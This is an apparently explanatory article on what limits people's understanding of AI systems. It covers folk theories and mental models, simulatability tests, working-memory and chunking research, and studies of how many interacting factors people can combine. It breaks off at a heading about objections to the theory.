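# How people understand the behaviour of complex AI systems, and what limits their understanding

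## What counts as understanding how an AI system behaves?

The study of how people understand AI systems belongs partly to psychology and partly to computer science. Psychologists study what people can notice, remember and work out about complicated things. Computer scientists build AI systems whose behaviour nobody wrote down in advance. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An automatic training process sets these values from examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. People who use or supervise such a model therefore have to form their own expectations of it. They can hold only a few things in mind and combine only a few factors at a time, and they start from whatever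 comes to mind most easily.

How much those limits matter depends on what one means by understanding.

### Predicting, anticipating errors, knowing the mechanism

People can understand a spam filter, a program that moves unwanted email to a junk folder, in different ways. One person may be able to say where the filter will put the next message. This is predictive understanding, the ability to say what a system will do with a new input, whether or not one knows how it works. Another person may know when the filter goes wrong, for instance that it tends to junk newsletters. An engineer may know how the program classifies a message from its text. People can have any of these abilities without the other two.

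Predicting an AI system's outputs differs from anticipating its errors. An error is a mismatch between the output and the right answer, so a person who can predict the output must also know the right answer to see an error coming. This is rarely a problem with spam, which most readers can recognise. But a doctor using a diagnostic system may be sure that it will call a scan cancerous and not know whether to believe it. To judge when to accept its advice and when to override it, she needs a sense of what Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Conversely, she might know that the system is unreliable on blurred scans without knowing which diagnosis it will give for one.

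Knowing a model's mechanism is another kind of understanding. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model *f* through pairs of inputs and outputs, (*x*, *f*(*x*)), for inputs *x* in a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes between input and output.

The weakness of the behavioural approach is that its test set is finite. Two models can give the same answers on every input anyone has tried and still compute them in very different ways. Suppose one spam filter responds to attempted fraud, while another responds to free webmail addresses because all the fraudulent messages in its training data came from them. The two behave alike until the fraudsters change their email provider. An observer who had learned to predict both filters perfectly would then be wrong about one of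 them, with no warning. This is a good reason to study a model's internal mechanism, but knowing the mechanism is not a substitute for being able to predict behaviour. A complete list of a network's parameters would contain everything that determines its next answer, but no one could predict that answer from the list unaided, because doing so would take billions of multiplications.

### A thermostat, a folk theory and a mental model

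People can predict much of what a home thermostat does without knowing how it works. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) draws on interviews with people in Michigan to describe two beliefs about thermostats. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it, and the furnace runs at a constant rate while it is on. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially correct. According to the valve theory, the thermostat works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce more heat per minute.

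The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but it gives householders many of the right answers. People who hold it expect higher settings to burn more fuel, and they do, although the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. They also expect to have to turn the dial up in colder weather, which is correct in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold.

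Partial knowledge of a mechanism can also lead someone to a worse answer than a false picture would. One woman told Kempton about her husband, who knew that the furnace switches itself on and off. He had concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, since the furnace must later reheat everything in the house. Kempton attributes the mistake to the man understanding the switch but not how a house loses heat.

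Kempton calls both beliefs folk theories. They are "folk" because a social group shares them and people pick them up from everyday experience or from one another, and "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to many situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. The term has a looser sense in writing about AI. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the informal and often incomplete beliefs that people fall back on when a system is too complex for them to picture properly. These beliefs may be about the motives of the people who built the system as much as about how it works.

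A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they can use to work through "what if" questions. As defined in the National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, it lets a user try out actions mentally before choosing one, and it also covers how the system works and why. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman requires only that the model be functional; it need not be technically accurate, and usually is not. Norman's standard suits AI better, since even the engineers lack a full account of how a large network works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) draws on earlier research on recommendation systems to distinguish functional mental models, which concern how to use a system, from structural ones, which concern how it works. The valve theory is a poor structural model but a fairly good functional one.

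It is also both a folk theory and a mental model, because the person who holds it can use it to predict what would happen at a higher setting. Many folk theories cannot be used this way. A belief that a social media company cares only about money may be true, but it does not let a user predict which of two posts will appear first.

### Three steps, and what can go wrong at each

Popowski and colleagues draw on psychology from the 1980s to explain how people build and use a mental model of a system. A person notices what the system responds to, combines these observations into one coherent model, and applies the model to a new case. The system's response then provides new observations, and the cycle repeats.

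Someone trying to work out what their spam filter does first has to notice which features of a message affect its decisions. They can only test the possibilities that occur to them, which limits what they find. Nearly everyone thinks of links and spelling mistakes, but if the filter responds to the hour a message arrived, most people will never think to check.

People must then fit what they have noticed into one picture, and they can hold and combine only so much. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now, has room for only a few items, so a great deal depends on whether the observations can be reduced to a single idea. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a snack machine. Behind the glass, a signal turns a metal spiral, which pushes a bag forward until it falls. A customer can ignore all of this and think only that the item they pay for will turn up in the opening.

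Finally, people use their picture of the filter to predict what it will do with a new message, which requires classifying the message as the filter would. Suppose they have correctly worked out that the filter blocks pushy sales mail. If their threshold for "pushy" is lower than the filter's, they will expect it to block some messages that it lets through, even though they have overlooked and forgotten nothing.

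Popowski and colleagues use these steps to derive what they call ACA theory, the claim that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it presents no obstacle at any step. Pairing one limit with each step slightly oversimplifies the problem. Norman observed that people's ability to run their mental models is severely limited, so the last step also uses up memory. And two people with perfect memories could still disagree about what counts as pushy, so that disagreement isn't due to a lack of mental capacity.

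### Work for the machine and work for the person

Popowski and colleagues distinguish computational complexity, the amount of work a machine must do to run a system, from cognitive complexity, the amount of work a person must do to grasp the system's behaviour and predict it. They argue that assuming simple programs are easy to understand and complex ones hard conflates the two.

A spam filter could add the number of links in a message to the number of capital letters in its subject line, then block totals above ten before noon and totals of ten or less from noon onwards. A message with four links and nine capitals has a total of thirteen, so the filter would block it at 11 a.m. but deliver it at 1 p.m. A programmer could write this filter in a few lines, and a computer could run it almost instantly, but anyone watching the junk folder would have great trouble discovering the rule. Even someone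 who knew the rule would have to count links and capitals and check the clock to predict what the filter would do with each message.

The complex filter passes each message to a large language model, a neural network trained on huge quantities of text, with the instruction to block any attempt to trick the reader out of money. Each decision takes billions of arithmetic operations. Yet most people could predict what the filter will do with a message in which a stranger offers a share of a lost fortune in return for a small advance fee. They already know what a scam is, and that is enough to predict the result as long as the model identifies scams much as they do.

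Some programs are simple in both senses, such as a filter that blocks every sender outside the user's address book. But the two kinds of complexity vary independently, so making a program smaller doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Cognitive complexity also depends on the person. A First Amendment expert may need only one familiar idea to understand a system that picks out the posts American hate speech law permits, while everyone else may have to keep track of many unrelated conditions.

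### Explanations, and two ways to test them

When an AI system is hard to understand, researchers often provide explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". In most experiments, an explanation is any information about a model that is meant to help a person understand its behaviour, such as a list of the words that most influenced a decision, a short set of rules, or a paragraph generated by a language model to explain its own output.

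Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system or present it in terms a human can understand. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, instead reserves "explanation" for an account of the mechanism that produced an output and "interpretation" for what the output means to the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Many computer scientists treat the two words as synonyms, which does little harm as long as they say what a person should be able to do with the information.

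The two main standards for judging an explanation are faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does, and simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict the model's outputs. Researchers usually measure simulatability by comparing people's predictions with and without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate, with faithfulness concerning the link between the explanation and the model's decision process, and simulatability concerning how useful the explanation is to its recipient. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports another view, on which an explanation is faithful to the extent that some predictor, however powerful, could recover the model's outputs from it. Simulatability is then the special case in which the predictor must be a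 person or a language model standing in for one. On this view, a full printout of a network's parameters would score perfectly on faithfulness and close to nothing on simulatability for a human reader. The valve theory of thermostats is a problem for this view, because it supports many correct predictions while misdescribing the device.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests that are now standard. In one, forward simulation, a person sees an input *x*, such as an email, along with an explanation, and must predict the model's output *f*(*x*). The correct answer is whatever the model will output, so if a spam filter will wrongly junk a birthday greeting, the person should answer "junk".

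In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input *x*, the explanation and the model's output *f*(*x*), and then considers a changed input, *x*′. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, use a version of this in which the participant changes one attribute of the input and succeeds if *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*). Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, make the change themselves and ask the person to predict *f*(*x*′), which is easier to do at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to explanations of language models.

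Both tests are easy to design badly. Some explanations include the model's predicted answer, so a participant who sees the explanation for a test item can copy the answer from it. Hase and Bansal therefore use different items for teaching and testing in the forward test. They also measure each participant's accuracy before and after showing the explanations, so that the difference reflects what the explanations added to the examples alone. Participants can also score well without understanding the model, because a good model is usually right. If it is right on 90 per cent of the test items, a participant who ignores the model and always gives the true answer will score 90 per cent. Hase and Bansal balance the items between those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, which cuts that participant's score to 50 per cent. When there are only two possible answers, this balance means that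 participants need some sense of when the model errs to do well.

Hase and Bansal take success on such tests as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs, but someone with a false theory can also predict correctly. A person who believes the valve theory of thermostats will correctly predict a large fuel bill for a neighbour who keeps the dial at 80 degrees Fahrenheit all winter. Suppose he is then asked whether a cold house with the dial at 68 would have reached 68 degrees sooner with the dial at 85. He will say yes, which is wrong because the furnace runs at the same rate at either setting. A question about a changed input can expose a false theory that ordinary questions missed, but only if the experimenter changes the right input.

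## How much can a person hold in mind, and what does chunking add?

Someone who has watched a spam filter for a month may have noticed that it blocks messages with many links, delivers anything from a colleague, blocks most attachments from strangers and lets more through at weekends. To predict what it will do with the next message, they have to keep all these patterns in mind while reading it. Most psychologists' estimates put the capacity of working memory at three to seven items. These estimates mean little unless we know what counts as one item, and the paper that made seven famous was largely about that.

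### Miller's two limits

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compared two kinds of experiment in which people seemed to reach a limit at about seven. One kind tests absolute judgement, the ability to identify a stimulus with nothing to compare it to. Irwin Pollack played listeners one tone at a time and asked them to identify each by number. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, and rarely did when there were four. They often made mistakes with five or more, and made many with fourteen.

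Miller measured these results in bits. One bit is the information a person needs to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Every doubling of the alternatives adds another bit, so picking out one of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, and identifying one of fourteen tones takes about 3.8. But however many tones Pollack used, the listeners' answers never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits about which one had sounded, equivalent to sorting the tones into about six classes without error. Other researchers had found 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. All the measurements Miller collected averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

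People can recognise hundreds of faces. Miller attributed this to faces differing in many ways at once, whereas Pollack's tones differed only in pitch. When listeners judged pitch and loudness together, they conveyed 3.1 bits, more than for either alone but well below the 4.8 bits that two independent judgements would give. With tones that varied in six ways, they reached 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 different sounds. Each added dimension raised the total but made judgements of each one less precise.

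The other kind of experiment tests immediate memory by having people repeat a list after hearing it once. If the same limit in bits applied here, people would remember fewer items when each item carried more information. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, for a total of about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so under that limit people would recall only two or three words. When Hayes tested this, people recalled about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), or 9 bits, and about five words, or 50 bits. The information recalled rose more than fivefold, while the number of items fell by less than half.

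So the amount of information limits absolute judgement, while the number of items limits immediate memory. This makes sense given the two tasks. A listener judging a tone must tell it apart from others close to it on a single scale, which gets harder as more tones are added. Someone recalling a list can easily tell "dog" from "tree" and only has to remember that "dog" was there, so it hardly matters how many other words the experimenter could have chosen.

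Miller called the units of immediate memory chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit because they have already learned the pattern. He admitted that the idea was not very definite. Hayes's five words contained about fifteen speech sounds, but the listeners could remember each word as one unit because they knew English.

### Turning eighteen digits into six

If memory holds a fixed number of chunks, a person can remember more by making each chunk bigger. Miller called this recoding, and illustrated it with a row of eighteen binary digits. His method works on any such row, for instance this one:

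0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1

This is about twice as many as most people can repeat after one hearing. But they can be split into threes:

011 110 001 101 010 111

Each group then gets a new name by ordinary binary arithmetic, in which the left digit is worth 4, the middle one 2 and the right one 1. So 011 becomes 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, 110 becomes 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and 001 becomes 1. The whole row is now:

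3 6 1 5 2 7

Eighteen items have become six, which most people can remember. No information is lost, because each new digit is one of eight possibilities and so carries three bits, for a total of eighteen. The person recovers the original row by turning each digit back into its group.

This helps most when the person knows the code well. Sidney Smith, whose work Miller reports, gave twenty people five or ten minutes to learn one of four such codes. All of them could then repeat longer rows of binary digits, but the gain was smaller than expected. Apparently they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic. He could already remember twelve recoded digits, so grouping binary digits in threes let him repeat about 36. With groups of four or five, he reached only about 40.

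Miller thought people mostly recode information by putting it into words. A user who sums up a month of observations as "it blocks scams" is recoding as Smith did, as long as they can recover the particular messages from the phrase.

### Why three or four is a better estimate than seven

Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and he did not claim to have found a capacity of seven. Cowan (2001) reviewed the later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* and put the limit at about four chunks, with a range of three to five.

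People do better than this on ordinary memory tests because they silently repeat the list to themselves, which psychologists call rehearsal, and group items into chunks, as they do with telephone numbers. Someone who recalls seven digits may be holding three chunks of two or three digits each, but an experimenter who counts digits will report a capacity of seven. Cowan therefore separates pure estimates of capacity, where the experimenter knows what the chunks are, from compound estimates, where nobody knows how many chunks there were.

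*Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan created chunks by teaching participants pairs of words, such as "brick" and "hat", until each pair was familiar. They also taught participants other words singly. The participants then saw lists of pairs or of single words and had to recall them. They had to keep talking while each list was on display so that they couldn't rehearse it. They recalled about three chunks, regardless of how long the list was or whether each chunk was one word or two.

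The results were different when people could rehearse. In an earlier experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026), they did equally well on eight single words and on four learned pairs when they had to recall the words in order. This looks like a limit of eight words, probably because rehearsing takes time and every word has to be said. Even with rehearsal blocked, Chen and Cowan found the constant limit of three chunks only when they gave credit for words recalled in the wrong position. When they required the right order, people did worse on longer lists. This matters for any system whose rules apply in sequence, with an early rule overriding a later one.

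Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan still put the limit at three or four, but Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list several estimates above six. They suspected that part of the disagreement came from the tasks. In one common task, people see an array of coloured squares and then say whether one has changed colour. Participants scored higher when they had five seconds to look than when they had about a tenth of a second, which Morra and colleagues attribute to recoding or chunking in the extra time. Supporters of a limit of seven rely on another task, which produced an estimate one unit higher than the brief version of the squares task. Morra and colleagues argue that the two tasks measure the same capacity, and that in the squares task people use one unit to remember how to do the comparison. If so, someone working through a rule about an AI system uses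 some of their capacity to remember the procedure and has less left for everything else.

The number also varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, experimenters have found that people can hold about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. A cautious estimate is that people can hold three or four familiar things without rehearsal, and fewer if the things are intricate and unfamiliar.

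### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what limits working memory. According to the slots theory, it has about four places, each of which holds one item precisely, and any further items are forgotten. According to the resource theory, there is no fixed number of places, but all the items share a limited resource, so each new item makes the memory of the others less precise.

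Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, describe a common test of whether memory has slots or a shared resource. Participants see several coloured bars at different angles, then see one of the bars in grey and pick its original colour from a colour wheel. Slots should produce a mixture of near-exact matches and blind guesses, whereas a shared resource should produce answers that drift further from the true colour as the number of bars grows. The two are hard to distinguish because a very vague memory produces answers that look like guesses.

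The slot and shared-resource theories of memory imply different mistakes. Suppose a bank clerk tries to remember six cut-offs that a loan-scoring model uses. If her memory has four slots, she will know four of the cut-offs exactly and not know the other two. If it has a shared resource, she will remember all six roughly, so she will predict the clear cases correctly but make mistakes on applicants near a cut-off.

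Soni and Frank built a computer simulation of brain circuits that combines the theories. It has separate stores, but it can merge similar items within one store. For example, it can store two bluish bars as a single "blue", which loses their exact shades but leaves room for a pink bar and a green one. Simulations that could merge items did better than those that couldn't, even when the ones that couldn't had more stores than there were items to remember. This was because the simulations that merged items had less to learn about where to put each item and how to find it again.

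Soni and Frank compare this to remembering "dairy, bread and fruit" for a shopping list of milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. Smith could recover every digit from his code, but a shopper who remembers only "dairy" can't work out whether to buy milk or butter. Most summaries people make of an AI system probably lose detail in the same way. For example, "It blocks pushy sales mail" is short because it leaves out how pushy the mail has to be.

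### How chunks fail

When Cowan and others moved from pairs to familiar triples such as "leather brief case", they found that people recalled somewhat less from large chunks than a constant number of chunks would predict. Norris and colleagues report that the best-fitting mathematical model allowed some chunks to break into their parts, so that one chunk could take up two or three places. It also allowed people to keep some chunks in long-term memory, which has no such limit, because they recalled long lists of single words better than the limit would predict. A capacity of three or four chunks fits the results only with these two additions.

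Norris and colleagues asked whether chunks save room in memory or only help people fill in words that have faded. If a known pair such as "brick, hat" takes up one place instead of two, people should remember the other words on the list better. If people still store each word separately and use their knowledge of the pair only to repair faded memories, they should remember the other words no better than usual. Across six experiments, the results looked like repair when the chunks were pairs and like saved room when they were triples. Norris and colleagues suggest that recoding takes some effort, and that a two-word chunk saves too little room to justify it.

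Repairing a partial memory can also introduce errors. People who half remember hearing the word "lisp" tend to recall the more common word "list". Similarly, someone who half remembers that a filter blocks messages from new senders if they contain many links may recall only that it blocks messages with many links. That rule is more familiar, and they would have no reason to doubt it. Miller noted a similar pattern in eyewitnesses, whose mistakes follow from the words they first used to describe the event to themselves.

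A chunk can also be slow to unpack. Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, showed people eight colours for 0.4 seconds, two in each corner of a screen. They then marked one position and asked which of two colours had been there. A person who remembers *k* of the eight colours and guesses the rest will be right with probability 0.5 + *k*/16, so they could work out *k* from accuracy. When the colours were arranged at random, *k* was 3.5, and correct answers took 1.11 seconds on average. When the colours always came in the same pairs, *k* rose to 4.8, but correct answers took 1.29 seconds. People also remembered more letters, but answered more slowly, when the letters formed common short words such as "GO" and "BY".

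In a further experiment with colours, Huang and Awh limited the time people had to answer. With 2.5 seconds, the familiar pairs raised *k* from 2.8 to 4.1. With one second, they raised it only from 2.3 to 2.4. Huang and Awh conclude that people hold only a label for each chunk and have to fetch its contents from long-term memory when they need them. A person supervising a fast system may therefore know its behaviour well enough to explain it when there is no rush, but still be unable to recall the details in time to use them.

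### Chess masters and scrambled boards

The best-known evidence that chunks come from knowledge is a chess study, *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973). A master, a strong club player and a beginner each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage also disappeared, so it had not come from a better memory in general.

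Chase and Simon used the pauses between placements to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. The players put down related pieces in quick succession and usually waited two seconds or more before starting another group. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns protecting one another. The master said he had trouble with positions that looked "unreasonable" or came in the middle of an exchange of pieces, because he could not get the sense of them.

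The master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones, 7.7 on average against the beginner's 5.3, although a fixed capacity should have given them the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have grouped his chunks into larger structures, or worked out where some pieces ought to be. The counts also depend on how researchers decide where a chunk ends, which is a general weakness of this research. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of a person who hears "The man ordered a scone and waited for his coffee" and recalls "The man ordered a scone waited coffee". By one standard method this person has recalled a single incomplete chunk, and by another, three.

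Three players is also a very small sample, and the result for random positions was slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected thirteen experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. In twelve of them, the strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest. If skill made no difference, that would happen less than twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, in which the beginner placed about three pieces and the master two.

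The advantage on random boards is small, though. A player rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a strong club player and a master, recalls about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon think that masters know so many patterns that they sometimes find one by chance among scattered pieces. Their computer model of chess memory also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more patterns from real games. The later finding therefore supports the idea of chunks, even though it corrects the experiment that made the idea popular.

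### Practice with one material

Chess masters need not have started with unusual memories, because practice can greatly increase how much a person can recall. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) followed an ordinary student who practised repeating random digits in a laboratory for more than 230 hours. His span rose from seven digits to 79.

The student, a keen runner, recoded the digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six, because the many ways he had learned to turn four digits into one item did not work for letters. The practice had not enlarged his working memory.

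Large chunks don't fully explain the student's recall, because 79 digits in groups of four still make about twenty groups. He also arranged these into larger groups, which gave him a fixed way to retrieve them from long-term memory. Ericsson and Kintsch later developed this into a general theory that experts learn to use long-term memory almost as if it were working memory. *Expert Memory* compares this theory with three others using evidence from chess players, and defends Chase and Simon's chunking theory against its critics. The theories differ on where experts store the information, but all start from knowledge the expert has built up in one field.

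### The same system for an expert and a novice

How much of a person's working memory a system takes up therefore depends on what that person has already learned. A hospital model might raise an alarm when a patient has a fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. A visitor who wants to predict the alarms has to remember four signs, which fills most or all of working memory. An experienced nurse recognises them as signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and has to remember only one thing. Popowski and colleagues call a system compact when a person can hold its behaviour in mind as a single concept, so the alarm is compact for the nurse but not for the visitor. When researchers measure an explanation's length in "cognitive chunks", the count also depends on the reader.

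The nurse's advantage depends on the model using a pattern she knows. If the alarm responded to pulse, day of admission, room temperature and the length of the patient's notes, she would be much like the chess master looking at a scrambled board. She might do slightly better than the visitor because she knows what a normal pulse is, but she would have to remember four separate things. She could learn the new pattern with practice, but the runner's trouble with consonants suggests that this might not help her with the next model if it relied on something else.

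Her concept could also mislead her. Doctors and nurses associate sepsis with low blood pressure, which this alarm ignores. A nurse who thinks of it as a sepsis alarm may expect it to go off for a patient with low blood pressure and no fever, while the visitor, who checks the four signs, would predict correctly. For most patients, though, the nurse has the easier job, and she doesn't have to combine the four signs, which people find hard even when the signs are written down.

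## How many interacting factors can a person combine?

A hospital visitor with the alarm's four signs written on a card doesn't have to remember them. But if a fast pulse counts for more when the patient also has a fever, the visitor still has to work out what the signs mean together.

Someone adding 79 and 86 in their head first adds 9 and 6, then keeps the result in mind while adding the tens. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, use this sum to separate storing information from processing it. The partial result only has to survive until the end, whereas the 9 and the 6 jointly determine an answer. Halford and colleagues argue that what limits reasoning is how many varying things a person can relate in one decision. Their example is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has only nine words, and a reader can look at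 it for as long as they like. It is hard because the reader has to settle who saw, met and slept, and whom they saw and met, all at once. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

### An interaction, from two factors to four

Factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a spam filter blocks 10 per cent of messages with few links from known senders and 20 per cent of those with many. For unknown senders, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Many links therefore raise the blocking rate by 10 percentage points for known senders and 40 for unknown ones. This is a two-way interaction, and its size is the difference between the two effects, 30 points. If many links added 10 points for every sender, there would be no interaction, and a person could learn the effects of links and sender separately and add them up.

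At weekends, many links still add 10 points for a known sender but only 20 for an unknown one, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 10. The two-way interaction between links and sender now depends on the day, which the statistics tutorial *Interaction (7 of 8)* defines as a three-way interaction.

All these figures are for messages without attachments. Attachments change the pattern again:

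| Attachment | Day | Sender | Blocked, few links | Blocked, many links | Effect of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Weekday | Known | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| No | Weekday | Unknown | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| No | Weekend | Known | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| No | Weekend | Unknown | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Yes | Weekday | Known | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Yes | Weekday | Unknown | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Yes | Weekend | Known | 20% | 30% | +10 |
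| Yes | Weekend | Unknown | 50% | 90% | +40 |

The table shows a four-way interaction. Links matter more when the sender is unknown, and this extra effect is larger on weekdays than at weekends, unless there is an attachment, in which case it is larger at weekends. Most readers will need to read that sentence more than once, even with the table in front of them. In a five-way interaction, this whole pattern would depend on a further factor, such as the language of the message, and the table would have 32 percentages instead of 16.

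According to the tutorial's next page, *Interaction (8 of 8)*, interactions among four or more variables are usually very difficult to interpret and rarely meaningful. That may be good advice for analysing an experiment, but nothing in a neural network's training stops it from using such interactions.

### Thirty academics and some bar graphs

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading graphs of interactions. Each problem showed a bar graph and an incomplete description, which the participant had to complete to match the graph. For example, the description might begin by saying that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. The participant then had to work out whether this preference was stronger for chocolate or carrot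 cakes, and how further factors changed that difference. Because the factors interacted, participants had to consider them all together and could not easily split the problem into smaller ones.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release about the study, Halford quoted a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

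Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave the cake problems to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. The students first saw worked examples and practised. Each student then did two problems of each kind, choosing from four answers while the graphs stayed on the screen.

| Problem | Students with both right | Answers right | Average time |
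|---|---|---|---|
| A pair of two-way interactions | 75 of 86 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 65 of 86 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| A pair of three-way interactions | 63 of 86 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 50 of 86 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Like the 2005 team, Du and Sun matched each complex interaction with a pair of simpler ones that had about as many words and the same number of bars. Students handled two three-way interactions as accurately as one, although they took longer. When a similar amount of information formed a single four-way interaction, accuracy fell. This is good evidence that relating pieces of information is harder than just having more of them to look at. Students still scored far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a four-way interaction is difficult but not impossible. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so the result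 for those rests on the 30 academics.

### What counts as one variable

Halford and colleagues measure relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate in a single decision. "Bigger than" relates two things, addition relates three (two numbers and their sum), and a proportion such as *a*/*b* = *c*/*d* relates four. They put the limit for adults at about four, and call it soft because it varies somewhat between people and studies. A task's complexity depends only on its hardest step, so counting a box of peas takes a long time but is not complex.

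This theory, from 1998, counts the outcome as a variable. Three interacting factors and their outcome make four variables, so a three-way interaction is at the limit. The 2005 study puts the limit at four factors, not counting the outcome. "People can relate four variables" may therefore mean three factors or four. Before the graph experiment, Halford and colleagues asked 30 staff and graduate students to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten chose two-way, fourteen three-way and six four-way. Together, the results suggest that most trained people can combine three factors fairly reliably and four with difficulty.

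A system can use many factors without being complex in this sense. Halford and colleagues check whether a set of facts can be split into simpler relations and put back together without loss. Suppose John played tennis at the school, and John and Mark both played soccer at the park. Each game was played in only one place, so a list of who played which game and a list of where each game was played are enough to recover all the facts. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the two lists no longer show whether John played soccer there too, so person, game and place have to be considered together.

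### Two ways round the limit

People understand some concepts that involve more than four variables, such as acceleration. Halford and colleagues attribute this to conceptual chunking and segmentation.

Conceptual chunking turns several related variables into one. Speed is distance divided by time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number and use it to think about acceleration. While treating speed as one number, the driver can't reason about how it relates to distance and time. To work out what happens to the speed when the same journey takes half as long, the driver has to go back to all three variables. Similarly, a user of the spam filter might combine an unknown sender and many links into "looks like bulk mail". This is easier to think about, but the user can't work out from it what would happen if the same sender sent a message with few links.

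Segmentation means splitting a task into steps that are each within the limit. If a filter gives points for twenty features and blocks any message with more than fifty points, a person can go through the features one at a time and keep only a running total. This works because the points for each feature don't depend on the other features. When factors interact, a person who considers them one at a time loses the needed information about how they combine.

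Finding the right steps can also be the hardest part of solving a problem. Halford and colleagues take this puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? If Sunday is day 1 and *x* is tomorrow, the puzzle becomes the equation *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which gives *x* = 4, or Wednesday. Anyone who remembers school algebra knows the steps for solving the equation, but the puzzle is much harder because the solver has to grasp how its parts fit together before they can divide it into steps.

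This also shows how the graph task differs from predicting a system. Someone with the spam table can predict what will happen to one message in four easy steps, by checking the attachment, then the day, the sender and the links. Describing the pattern, or discovering it from a month of messages, requires comparing many rows at once.

### Objections to the theory

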